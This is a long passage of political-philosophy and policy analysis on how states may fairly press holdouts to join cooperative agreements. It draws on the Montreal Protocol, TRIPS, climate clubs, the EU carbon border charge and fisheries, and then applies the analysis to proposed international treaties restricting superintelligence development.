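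Unfairness normally reduces what a state owes but doesn't remove it. Suppose the ten states with an aggregate-effort good all restrain themselves, so that each receives a benefit of 10, but the agreement makes one poor state bear 8 of the total burden of 50. The other nine bear about 4.7 each. The poor state still gains 2 compared with no agreement, but it bears 3 more than an equal share. It can fairly refuse the extra 3, but not the whole contribution, unless it is so poor that even an equal share is too much. If the work is hard to divide differently, the nine could pay it 3 between them, and all ten states would then gain 5.

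Rich states also complain about fairness. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that required new limits from industrialized countries but not from developing ones. Many developing countries thought it would be unfair to require new limits from them too, because industrialized countries had caused most of the problem. Under Christiano's requirement of a feasible alternative, a state that sincerely objects to its share should be able to say what it would consider fair. It can show good faith by contributing that much while the dispute continues.

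He also thought the negotiations themselves had to be fair. Ideally, a state's bargaining power would depend on its population and on how much it stood to gain or lose, but in practice it often depends on wealth. He suggested that, without a large transfer of wealth, poor countries should negotiate together, as workers do in trade unions. He also suggested holding talks in open conferences, where rich states might be ashamed to press their advantage too far.

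An unfair division of burdens is a good reason to renegotiate, but it does not cancel a legal duty that a state has already accepted. Before a state has joined, unfairness mainly undermines the moral case for making it bear its full share. Unfairness is a weaker excuse for endangering others. Stilz allowed, however, that a people that lacks secure homes, a minimally just government or self-rule may be justified in some actions that damage others' basic interests, as long as they are necessary and proportionate. Other states would then do better to provide what that people lacks than to punish it.

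### The argument from results

Some theorists answer all these objections by pointing to what an institution achieves. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing mainly about the European Union, distinguished between input and output legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects what the people want, and output legitimacy if it effectively promotes their common welfare. An institution that prevented a catastrophe could have substantial output legitimacy even if some states had never agreed to its rules. However, Scharpf regarded output legitimacy as more limited, and did not think it justified governing people in every area.

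Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a related test in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). An institution should provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative. Suppose a voluntary agreement would make the world better off by 18 units, and an institution that could bind every state would make it better off by 20. Only the extra 2 units support giving the institution the power to bind.

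Buchanan and Keohane did not think comparative benefit was enough. They also wanted institutions to respect basic human rights, live up to their own stated aims and procedures, and have the continuing consent of democratic states. Their test therefore gives little support to the argument that good results make consent unnecessary.

Christiano raised the separate problem that if an institution usually gives good directives, a state could follow the good ones and ignore the rest. The institution's record does not explain why the state should obey a directive it thinks is mistaken.

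The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people would act better by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. Christiano replied with an example adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run one of their weapons factories because a more capable and committed chemist would otherwise do it. He can keep the job, and so slow production, only by obeying orders without question. George therefore does more good by following the Nazis' orders than by acting on his own judgment, but they have no rightful authority over him.

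The example is extreme, and Christiano accepted that some institutions may get a weaker form of authority from their results. Results matter most when nearly everyone recognizes the danger and consent-based arrangements have failed to prevent it. They matter less when states disagree about what counts as a benefit, because the institution's supporters would then be judging its success by their own values.

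### Votes, payments and the right to leave

Negotiators can design an agreement to meet some of these objections. A vote can settle a dispute about values or evidence without anyone having to admit they were wrong. It can also protect weak states if it gives them enough influence. A vote does less to answer a people that claims the right to govern itself, unless that people agreed beforehand to accept the result. Stilz would let a qualified majority of the representatives of the world's peoples authorize rules without every state's agreement, but only rules that peoples need in order to live together as equals, and only if the rules were minimally just and left each people room to make its own choices.

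Compensation is a good response when a state has to bear more than its share, but a poor one when a people objects to being ruled by others. Similarly, few citizens would consider a cash payment a fair exchange for their right to vote.

A right to leave gives a people more control, because they can reverse a decision they regret. But for many public goods, a state that leaves becomes a free rider again. A state may also leave to avoid being held to account. According to Pavel, Canada withdrew certain fishing disputes from the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction two days before adopting a law that allowed it to board foreign boats in international waters. After Canada seized a Spanish trawler in 1995, the Court ruled that it could not hear Spain's complaint.

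Lister proposed delaying a state's withdrawal from a court's jurisdiction by at least six months to a year. Pavel objected that a government could plan its violation further ahead. That is true, but a delay also gives other states time to negotiate or protect themselves.

How much notice the other members need depends on the good. If a state leaves an agreement to cut emissions, a year's notice may be enough, because one more year of its emissions will not usually ruin what the others have achieved. With a weakest-link good, the notice period should be longer than the time a state needs to become dangerous. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

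## Means of pressing holdouts to comply

After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other members could no longer hold it to the treaty's rules, but they could still decide whether to trade with it, help it or threaten it. States have similar choices with any holdout. From least to most intrusive, they can refuse to share a benefit, restrict trade, charge for goods at the border, deny access to a shared resource, or use force. This order is approximate, because a charge on a country's main export can hurt it more than a ban on trade in a few chemicals.

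International law limits how states may press holdouts. An unfriendly but lawful act, such as ending voluntary aid, is called retorsion, and a state needs no special justification for it. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, and a state may use one only in response to another state's breach and in proportion to it. Refusing to join a treaty is not in itself a breach, so unless the Security Council orders stronger measures, other states may respond to free riding alone only with acts that would be lawful anyway.

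### Refusing a club good

Withholding a club good usually leaves an outsider no worse off than if the club had never existed. States can legally withhold such goods because they have no general duty to share what they produce. In 1986, the International Court of Justice even declined to treat American cuts in aid to and trade with Nicaragua as unlawful intervention under customary law, although it found that the trade embargo violated a treaty between the two countries.

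Denying benefits to holdouts has a mixed record. Guzman judged that efforts to deny benefits to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had been too weak to bring in the last four. India's case shows one reason. In 1992, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states, which under the treaty's definition include India, unless those states opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India stayed out anyway, and in 2008 the exporters exempted it at the urging of the United States, so it gained access to the trade without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Denying a benefit works only if the outsider values the benefit more than its freedom to stay out, and if the members don't give in first.

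### The TRIPS bargain

The World Trade Organization offered a club good that few countries could do without. Developed countries had failed for years to get worldwide agreement on stronger patents and copyrights. They produced most of the inventions that such rules would protect, while developing countries benefited from cheap access to them. The deadlock ended when negotiators included an agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, in the package that created the WTO in 1995, which countries had to accept in full to join.

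Guzman offered two readings of this bargain. On the first, developed countries opened their markets further in exchange for what they wanted, so both sides gained. On the second, developed countries got what they wanted by removing the option of keeping existing trade terms while refusing TRIPS. The WTO replaced the old trading system, so a developing country had to accept the new rules or lose its place in the trading system. Its acceptance was therefore no evidence that it had gained.

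Suppose the old system was worth 10 units to a developing country and the new trade concessions were worth another 4. The country would end up with 11, a gain, if its losses from TRIPS were 3, but with 8, a loss, if they were 6. It would sign in both cases, because staying outside would leave it with nothing. The two readings therefore differ over what the package was worth to the country compared with the old system, which can't be inferred from its signature.

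Guzman did not define exactly when pressure cancels consent. He noted that handing money to an armed thief is not consent, while buying food at a fixed price normally is, even though the customer needs food to live. One difference is that the thief threatens something the victim already owns, whereas the shopkeeper only declines to give away his own goods. The developed countries' position was somewhere in between. They were legally free to leave the old trade agreement, but other countries had built industries around it and opened their own markets in return. Similarly, even if a landlord is entitled to end a lease, the tenant could fairly complain if he used that right to make her buy his car.

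TRIPS is binding, since economic pressure does not make a treaty void. But consent given under such pressure loses much of its moral value, because it does not show that a people freely chose the rule. Such pressure may not secure much cooperation either. Guzman observed that most developing countries would have preferred not to have the TRIPS obligations and that compliance had been a major problem.

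Developed countries could reply that the others had been free riding on their research, since one country's use of a formula leaves no less of it for anyone else. This reply has some merit, but fair play requires each country to contribute only its fair share. TRIPS eventually required India to grant patents for at least twenty years, the same minimum it set for Switzerland. A fair scheme for funding research would probably have required less of India, the poorer country.

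### Restricting trade

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions more narrowly, to protect the ozone layer and the treaty itself. UNEP's *Article 4*, the text published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the restrictions on trade with non-parties:

1. From January 1990, each party had to ban imports of the first group of controlled substances, which included the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Factories outside the treaty lost their customers inside it.
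2. From January 1993, each party had to ban exports of these substances to non-parties. A country without factories of its own would then have trouble obtaining them. The original 1987 text, also published by UNEP, applied this ban only to exports from developing-country parties, but the parties later extended it to everyone.
3. The parties had to list products that contained the substances and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. A party that objected to the list in time did not have to apply it.
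4. They also had to consider restricting goods made with the substances but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided that this was not feasible.
5. Parties undertook to discourage exports of technology for making or using the substances, and to stop giving new aid, credit or insurance for such exports. Technology for recycling, destroying or replacing the substances was exempt.

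The parties added similar bans as they brought more substances under control. For each substance, a "non-party" includes any state that has not accepted the limits on it, so a government that joins the original treaty but rejects a later amendment can't keep trading freely in the substances that amendment covers. The ban on trade in hydrofluorocarbons, the most recent group, takes effect in 2033.

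Article 4 also exempts a non-party from the trade restrictions if the parties' meeting finds that it fully complies with the control measures and has supplied the data to show it. The restrictions therefore penalize a state's conduct rather than its refusal to sign. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* records that the parties considered Colombia's case under this exemption.

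Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Barrett credited the threat of trade restrictions with deterring states from staying out. He argued that states believed the threat because members had their own reasons to restrict trade, since production that moved to non-members would undermine members' cuts and take business from their companies.

Trade restrictions can also change the kind of game that states are playing. In the ten-state example of an aggregate-effort good, a state gains 4 by staying out. Suppose an outsider loses 0.6 for each member that bans trade with it. It would lose 3.6 if six members did so, which is less than it gains by staying out, but 4.2 if seven did. Once seven states have joined, the other three do better by joining too. This resembles a coordination game, and the difficulty is getting enough states to join at the start. The Protocol addressed this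 by taking effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

It is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions achieved, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. There is also evidence for other explanations. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in "The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good" (1997), found that the early cuts in CFC emissions were consistent with countries acting in their own interest, without real cooperation. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' costs. Both governments faced the trade restrictions and the prospect of payment at the same time, so we can't tell from their decisions which mattered more.

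Probably the restrictions made staying out unattractive and the payments made joining affordable. Barrett thought the payments also made the threat fair, because poor countries did not have to choose between a cost they could not afford and a loss of trade. The threat also helped with compliance. When Russia indicated it would miss its targets, the other parties implied they might restrict its trade, and Barrett reported that this worked.

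The legal basis was less secure. Barrett thought the restrictions fairly obviously violated the trade rule against discriminating between countries, though nobody had complained to the WTO. But trade law has exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve natural resources. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against American restrictions on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. They accepted a revised version in 2001, after the United States had tried to negotiate more widely and had allowed exporters to use comparably effective methods. Article 4's exemption for states that comply without joining would probably help in defending the restrictions for the same reason.

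Some campaigners want to copy the Protocol's approach. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* proposes that members of a plastics treaty ban imports of plastics and their raw materials from non-parties. This would be harder than banning a few chemicals, since most traded goods contain plastic or are packaged in it.

### Tariffs and climate clubs

Greenhouse gases pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, because producing almost anything causes some emissions. Nordhaus avoided it by proposing a tariff that does not depend on how goods are made. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

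If a country sells $200 billion of goods to the club each year, a 3% tariff would collect up to $6 billion annually. The country's exporters and their customers would share that burden, and the country would join if its own losses exceeded the cost of the carbon price. The tariff is meant only to induce countries to join. Nordhaus rejected duties based on the carbon content of imports, partly because they are complicated and too small to induce many countries to join. Such duties would miss most of a typical country's emissions, which come from things it doesn't export, such as electricity for its own homes.

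Nordhaus tested tariffs of up to 10% in a model that divided the world into fifteen regions. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of roughly 2% or 3% brought most or all of them into the club. At $50 a tonne, high participation was still possible with somewhat higher tariffs. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff left many regions outside. A club could therefore induce large cuts but perhaps not the deepest ones, because a higher carbon price makes joining more expensive without raising the penalty for staying out.

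The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted states to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, but those amendments would need the consent of some of the countries that would face the tariffs. Without the amendments, a uniform tariff on non-members would be hard to defend under existing trade rules, because it would apply equally to wind turbines and coal-fired steel. No group of states has tried such a club, so the predicted participation is untested.

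### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the kind of duty that Nordhaus rejected. It has applied in full since January 1, 2026, to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. European producers of these goods need permits for their emissions, and the charge is meant to stop production from moving to countries where emissions cost less.

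Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide released in making the goods. According to CM Trade Law (2026), they can subtract the emissions for which European producers would still receive free permits, and any emissions already covered by a carbon price paid abroad. The certificate price follows the price of European permits, and was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026) and €75.28 for the second (Argus Media, 2026). Importers already owe certificates for this year's imports, which go on sale in February 2027.

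The charge could be large for some exporters. Smith (2026), in *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component*, calculated a charge of €254 on each tonne of a common type of Indian steel if the importer relies on the EU's default estimate of emissions. Measuring a mill's actual emissions might reduce that to about a fifth. In 1999, Barrett thought it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded good. The EU has made the task manageable by covering only a few basic materials, but the fivefold difference suggests measurement remains a serious problem, especially for small companies that can't afford it. Das (2026), in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, described small Indian exporters facing added costs and weaker European demand.

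The charge doesn't depend on whether a country has joined a climate treaty. India is a party to the Paris Agreement, yet the charge applies to its steel because Indian producers don't face a carbon price like Europe's. The EU therefore penalizes a difference in policy, although the Paris Agreement lets each party choose its own policies.

Many of the affected states have objected. According to S&P Global, Brazil, South Africa, India and China called carbon border taxes "discriminatory". In August 2026, environment ministers from BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes those four countries and Russia, rejected such charges as trade barriers (Choubey, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*, 2026). In November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) reported growing opposition ahead of that year's UN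 climate conference.

Russia challenged the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) at the WTO, which set up a panel on September 25, 2026 to hear the case. According to Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, the two central rules are that a WTO member must treat all its trading partners equally and must treat imports no worse than domestic goods. Subtracting foreign carbon prices from the charge makes the first rule harder to satisfy, since identical steel from two countries can face different charges. Russia also argues that the EU's free permits are an illegal export subsidy, because the EU considers exports when deciding which industries receive them.

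The EU replied in July that its charge treats everyone even-handedly and that it had designed the charge to comply with WTO rules (EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026)). It refused to discuss the details with Russia, saying Russia could not expect to use those rules to gain better market access while waging war on Ukraine. A ruling may therefore change little between the EU and Russia. The WTO has also lacked a working appeals body since December 2019, so a losing party can usually block a ruling by appealing. But the panel's reasoning would matter to other exporters. Thailand and seventeen others reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to the Thai newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026).

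EU member governments have agreed a position on extending the charge to more products and closing loopholes, according to a statement republished by EACCNY (2026), a transatlantic chamber of commerce. Some exporting countries have meanwhile moved towards their own carbon prices. Brazil passed a carbon market law in December 2024, and Turkey did so in July 2025. The charge gives them a reason to do this. If Turkey collected €30 a tonne from its steelmakers, importers would owe the EU about €45 a tonne instead of €75, and the €30 would stay in Turkey. But both countries had been planning carbon markets for years, so it is too early to say how much the EU's charge has achieved.

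In *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025), from the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, Alfonso Medinilla writes that some developing countries could gain from the charge if they had cheap renewable power and could afford to invest in cleaner factories. He also acknowledges that many see the EU's growing list of requirements as a restriction on how they industrialize. The charge's fairness is easiest to question in poor countries, where a steelmaker pays the same price per tonne as one in a rich country even though the poor country may have emitted very little in the past. The EU could answer much of this complaint by returning the money to poor countries to fund cleaner industry.

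### Denying access to a shared resource

A shared fishery differs from the climate because states can, in principle, stop a particular outsider from using it. The 200-mile fishing zones turned many fish stocks from a common resource into something close to national property, but some stocks move across the zone boundaries. In 1994, the organization that manages fishing in the northwest Atlantic set quotas for turbot, and Spain and Portugal refused to accept theirs. Canada could keep Spanish and Portuguese boats out of its own zone, but the boats could fish the same stock just outside it.

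The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement covers fish that straddle the 200-mile line and fish that migrate over long distances, such as tuna. Where a regional organization manages a stock, only states that join the organization or agree to apply its rules may fish for it. Any state with a real interest in the fishery is entitled to join.

Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a party that neither joins the regional fisheries organization nor agrees to apply its rules must keep its boats away from the stock. Other parties may board and inspect its boats on the high seas, even if it does not belong to the organization. The Agreement therefore binds a state to rules made by an organization it never joined. This is unusually close to what fair play would require, because the members cut their catches so that the stock can recover, and an outsider that fishes it freely takes the fish they left.

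But the Agreement binds only its parties, which now number more than ninety. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, signed it in 1996 but has not ratified it. China must still follow the rules of the regional organizations it has joined. A state that has joined neither the Agreement nor the organization keeps its general right to fish on the high seas and a vague duty to cooperate in conservation. Members may discourage its boats only by other lawful means, such as refusing to let them land their catch.

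Pressure on holdouts has sometimes worked. In 1996, the organization that manages Atlantic tuna told its members to ban imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose boats were undermining its quotas. All three countries later joined the organization. Shipowners can weaken such measures by registering their boats in another country that is not bound by the rules, so members have to keep pursuing the same boats under new flags.

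Newcomers have a better complaint than those three countries did. Organizations often divide quotas according to past catches, which favours countries that built large fleets early and may have depleted the stock. A poor country that wants to start fishing can fairly ask for a share, even if existing members must then take less. If the members offer it nothing, it is not free riding by refusing their terms.

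### Force

In March 1995, before the Fish Stocks Agreement was adopted, Canada seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from Newfoundland. After a tense standoff, the two sides agreed on joint rules for the stock. Iceland had also used some force in its disputes with Britain, cutting British fishing lines and boarding boats. Guzman treated both disputes as steps towards better management. However, they are weak evidence for using force more generally, because all the governments involved were allies that wanted to avoid a war.

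The UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization. Neither refusing to join a treaty nor overfishing is an armed attack, so neither justifies force in self-defence. A state that considers a holdout dangerous might claim to be defending itself in advance, but most lawyers accept such a claim only when an attack is imminent, if they accept it at all.

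Force can also make a danger worse. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Israel suspected it of seeking nuclear weapons and bombed one of its reactors in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. The bombing destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit and encouraged work in places they did not know about.

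### What fair play can justify

Fair play justifies taking away a free rider's unfair advantage. In the ten-state example, the state that stays out gains 4, and an equal share of the members' burden would be 4.5. A penalty between those figures would remove the reason to stay out without taking more from the state than its share. A penalty of 20 might work more reliably, but it would exceed that share by 15.5, and fair play can't justify the excess.

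Member states hardly need the fair-play argument to justify withholding an ordinary club good, since it is theirs to share. The argument does give them a reason to treat free riders differently from other outsiders. That reason is not strong enough when the good is something people can't safely go without, such as vaccines during an epidemic, because withholding it would hurt people who had no part in their government's decision.

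The fair-play argument can also support trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol. They apply to the substances members have given up, and they keep outsiders from profiting from that sacrifice. A general tariff such as Nordhaus's is harder to justify because it burdens exporters who have nothing to do with the problem. It might be acceptable if the total stayed close to the outsider's fair share and poor countries paid less or nothing. A border charge should meet the same conditions and give credit for other ways of cutting emissions. The EU's charge gives credit for carbon prices but not directly for other policies, such as subsidies for clean power. However, a mill that uses clean power may owe less.

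Denying access to a fishery fits the fair-play principle best, provided that outsiders can join the agreement on fair terms. The outsider loses only a share of what the members' own restraint has preserved. An outsider who fishes also leaves less for the members, so they can complain of harm as well as unfairness.

Seizing ships, cutting off most of a country's trade or using armed force requires a stronger reason, and probably only the duty to prevent serious harm is strong enough. If the outsider breaches that duty, the states it injures may be entitled to take countermeasures, though not to use force. The danger determines how much pressure is proportionate. The nine states in the weakest-link example could justify far heavier pressure on a spoiler than on a free rider, because they lose far more to a spoiler. But since a small payment or penalty should be enough to change the spoiler's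 mind, harsher measures would be hard to defend unless the nine had already tried milder ones or had no time to.

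## Whether outsiders would be free riders on AI restraint

AI restraint means an agreed limit on developing or deploying AI systems that states judge too dangerous. The obligations of states outside the agreement would depend on what the restraint achieves and on what each of them can build. If most states accepted the limit and a few carried on, the few might look like free riders who enjoy safety at the others' expense, but a state can't enjoy safety that its own conduct destroys. Many other outsiders would have no dangerous AI to give up.

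The most developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles intended to keep anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think the halt might have to last decades and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to it.

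### How the draft would restrain its members

The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, would head the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, and its amendments would take effect for every member. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely by giving fifteen states seats on its council and every member a vote in a general conference.

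Under the MIRI draft, members would prohibit AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so members would also have to stop research aimed at making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

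Inspectors would mainly track chips, which are easier to find than software. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. The drafters estimate that sixteen H100s could perform 10²² calculations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴.

### What members would do about outsiders

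MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says that Article I would not require members to enforce the ban against outsiders, but would require them to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by members that did. A member could therefore decline to join sanctions, but it could not help the target evade them.

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. Other advanced chips could go to outsiders only with authorization and tracking. Outsiders could still remotely rent AI chips located in member states, where monitors could check how they were used, though the drafters suggest that members might end this too. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the article does not exempt outsiders that comply without joining. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the drafters propose a special arrangement modelled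 on the one that lets inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In a separate post about states that stay outside, MIRI also proposed inducements to join. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help for poorer countries. Members would also ban imports of AI services from outsiders, whose companies could otherwise undercut firms that have to pay for safety and monitoring.

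If an outsider went ahead anyway, Article XII would allow members to take what the draft calls Protective Actions. Except in emergencies, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its facilities. A member that took such action would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the threat as a pretext for changing the outsider's government or annexing territory, and the Executive Council would review its actions.

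The draft formally gives outsiders no treaty duties, which is consistent with Article 34 of the Vienna Convention. In practice, it would come close to applying the members' limits to everyone, because its definitions count any unauthorized AI development above the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. An outsider that trained another model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore face Protective Actions, even if nobody could show that the model was dangerous.

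The drafters base these actions on the right of self-defence, which they think may have to be pre-emptive because superintelligence could act too quickly for states to respond. Most lawyers would want evidence of an imminent attack, and a training run is not obviously one. Members would agree not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, but their agreement could not bind the state they attacked. The drafters cite the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme around 2010 and the air strikes on it in 2025. Those cases show that states sometimes use force in this way, but not that the law allows it.

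A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This is much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let North Korea leave with its nuclear facilities intact.

### Starting without the superpowers

Another proposal assumes that neither the United States nor China will join at first. Middle powers, which can't compete seriously in the AI race, would form a coalition and pressure all other states. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India together would roughly qualify.

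These members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would move on to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on these steps in advance and take them together, so that no single member faced all the retaliation. They hope that each superpower would eventually see an advantage in joining, because it could then help isolate the other.

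Such a coalition would start out weaker than the Montreal Protocol's first members, because middle powers do little of the research they would be trying to stop. But some of them make things the leading developers need. According to MIRI, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and two of the three main suppliers of memory for AI chips are South Korean.

A critic of the proposal pointed out that the United States could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive. This seems to be a serious problem, given American threats before the 2025 shipping vote. Supporters have suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but these might also discourage states from joining. They also admit that the plan depends on acting early. A superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach and will bring total victory may accept even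 complete economic isolation for a few years.

### Preventing a catastrophe

The MIRI draft is mainly meant to protect against a catastrophe that any one developer could cause. MIRI describes this protection as what economists would call a weakest-link good. A state that ran a reckless project outside the agreement would be a spoiler, because that one project could, in MIRI's words, "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states".

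Whether outsiders would be free riders depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose three developers can build superintelligence and their projects would succeed or fail independently. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe.

| Developers that go ahead | If each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3% | 27% | 99.9% |
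| Two | 2% | 19% | 99% |
| One | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If three developers each run a project with a 1% risk, each one that holds back removes about the same amount of danger, so safety is close to an aggregate-effort good. If each project carries a 90% risk, safety is a weakest-link good, because the first two developers to hold back remove less than 10 percentage points of risk between them and the third removes the remaining 90.

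The risks from different AI projects would probably not be independent, because developers use similar methods. If three projects share a flaw that creates a 10% risk, the risk stays at 10% until the last developer stops. Even a fairly modest risk can therefore have a weakest-link structure.

People who disagree about the danger may therefore also disagree about how a holdout affects them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, so they would regard any state that builds it as a spoiler. A government that puts the risk at 1% for each independent project would regard the same state as adding to a shared danger. It might still object to the risk the holdout imposed on its people, but it could not say that the holdout had made everyone else's restraint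 useless.

A spoiler in this case would also endanger itself, unlike the one in the earlier weakest-link example, which gained 7 from its lead. Suppose restraint by everyone is worth 5 to a state, winning the race safely is worth 100, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% expects to lose 10 by racing, so it prefers restraint if it can rely on the others, but one that puts the chance at 5% expects to gain 45 and will race.

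The more worried government faces a coordination game, so good verification might be enough to persuade it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that the superintelligence race as a whole is a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer to cooperate but fear that others will not. The less worried government would need new evidence of the danger, or a penalty worth more than 40. In the earlier example, a penalty of just over 2 would have been enough, so the hope that a small penalty can persuade a spoiler may not apply to AI.

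MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some powerful actors could not be deterred, because the prospect of unlimited wealth and power attracts them whatever the risk. Coalition members would have to make it impossible for these actors to build superintelligence, which is the main reason for denying them chips. If a few countries control the chip supply, they can protect everyone without persuading every government, which makes safety more like a single-best-effort good.

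That control may not last. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that the first superintelligence project would need so many resources that only wealthy states with their own AI companies, data centres and chip factories could attempt it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. It suggests that channelling AI's development may be more feasible than restricting it.

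Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen to a third each year. At that rate, a model that would take sixteen H100s two years to train today would take them less than a month in three years. Progress should be slower if most of the world's researchers stop, and MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years to overcome its disadvantage. But as long as research continues somewhere, the number of actors able to undermine an agreement will grow.

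### Buying time

Restraint can be worthwhile even if it only delays superintelligence. Researchers would have longer to learn how to control AI systems, and companies would have less reason to skip safety tests for fear of a rival close behind. These benefits come in degrees, so they depend more on the sum of states' efforts. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

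The effect of restraint on AI development depends on which states exercise it, as well as on the total amount. If China paused while the United States continued, the most advanced systems would arrive almost as soon as if neither had paused. Safety research is closer to an aggregate-effort good, whose supply depends on everyone's combined effort, because a method published in one country can help developers everywhere.

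The estimates from Scher and colleagues cover how quickly developers could catch up with existing models, not what a state could do alone. A company close behind the leaders may depend on foreign chips or on the leaders' published methods, and it might slow down if the leaders stopped. The gaps may have changed since 2025, and the estimates may leave out stronger models that companies have not released. Building superintelligence might also take much longer than catching up with today's best model.

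A state outside the agreement could free-ride on the extra time. Suppose the United States and China halt, and a third state is two years behind them. For those two years, the third state faces less danger and can use the safety research that others publish. It gets the same protection as the members while its own companies close the gap.

A state outside the agreement may also gain in ways that resemble leakage in climate policy. MIRI expects that companies outside the agreement could take business from companies inside it, and that some researchers might move abroad to continue working. Fairly few people can advance the most capable AI, so even a handful of departures could help an outsider considerably. The companies that lost business would have a reason to lobby their own governments against joining.

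If the third state stops once it catches up, it has been a free rider for two years but has not ruined anything. If it continues towards superintelligence, it ends the delay and becomes a spoiler. If members waited until then to complain, a mild penalty would no longer work.

### Would outsiders owe anything in fairness?

MIRI wants inducements to reduce free riding, but it does not argue that outsiders would owe the members a fair share. Applying the five conditions of fair play to AI restraint extends the philosophers' work to a case they did not have in mind.

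The first condition is that others are cooperating and producing a benefit. This condition is not yet met, because no state has adopted either proposal. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer AI models in Europe, but it regulates how they manage risks and does not prevent them from building more capable systems.

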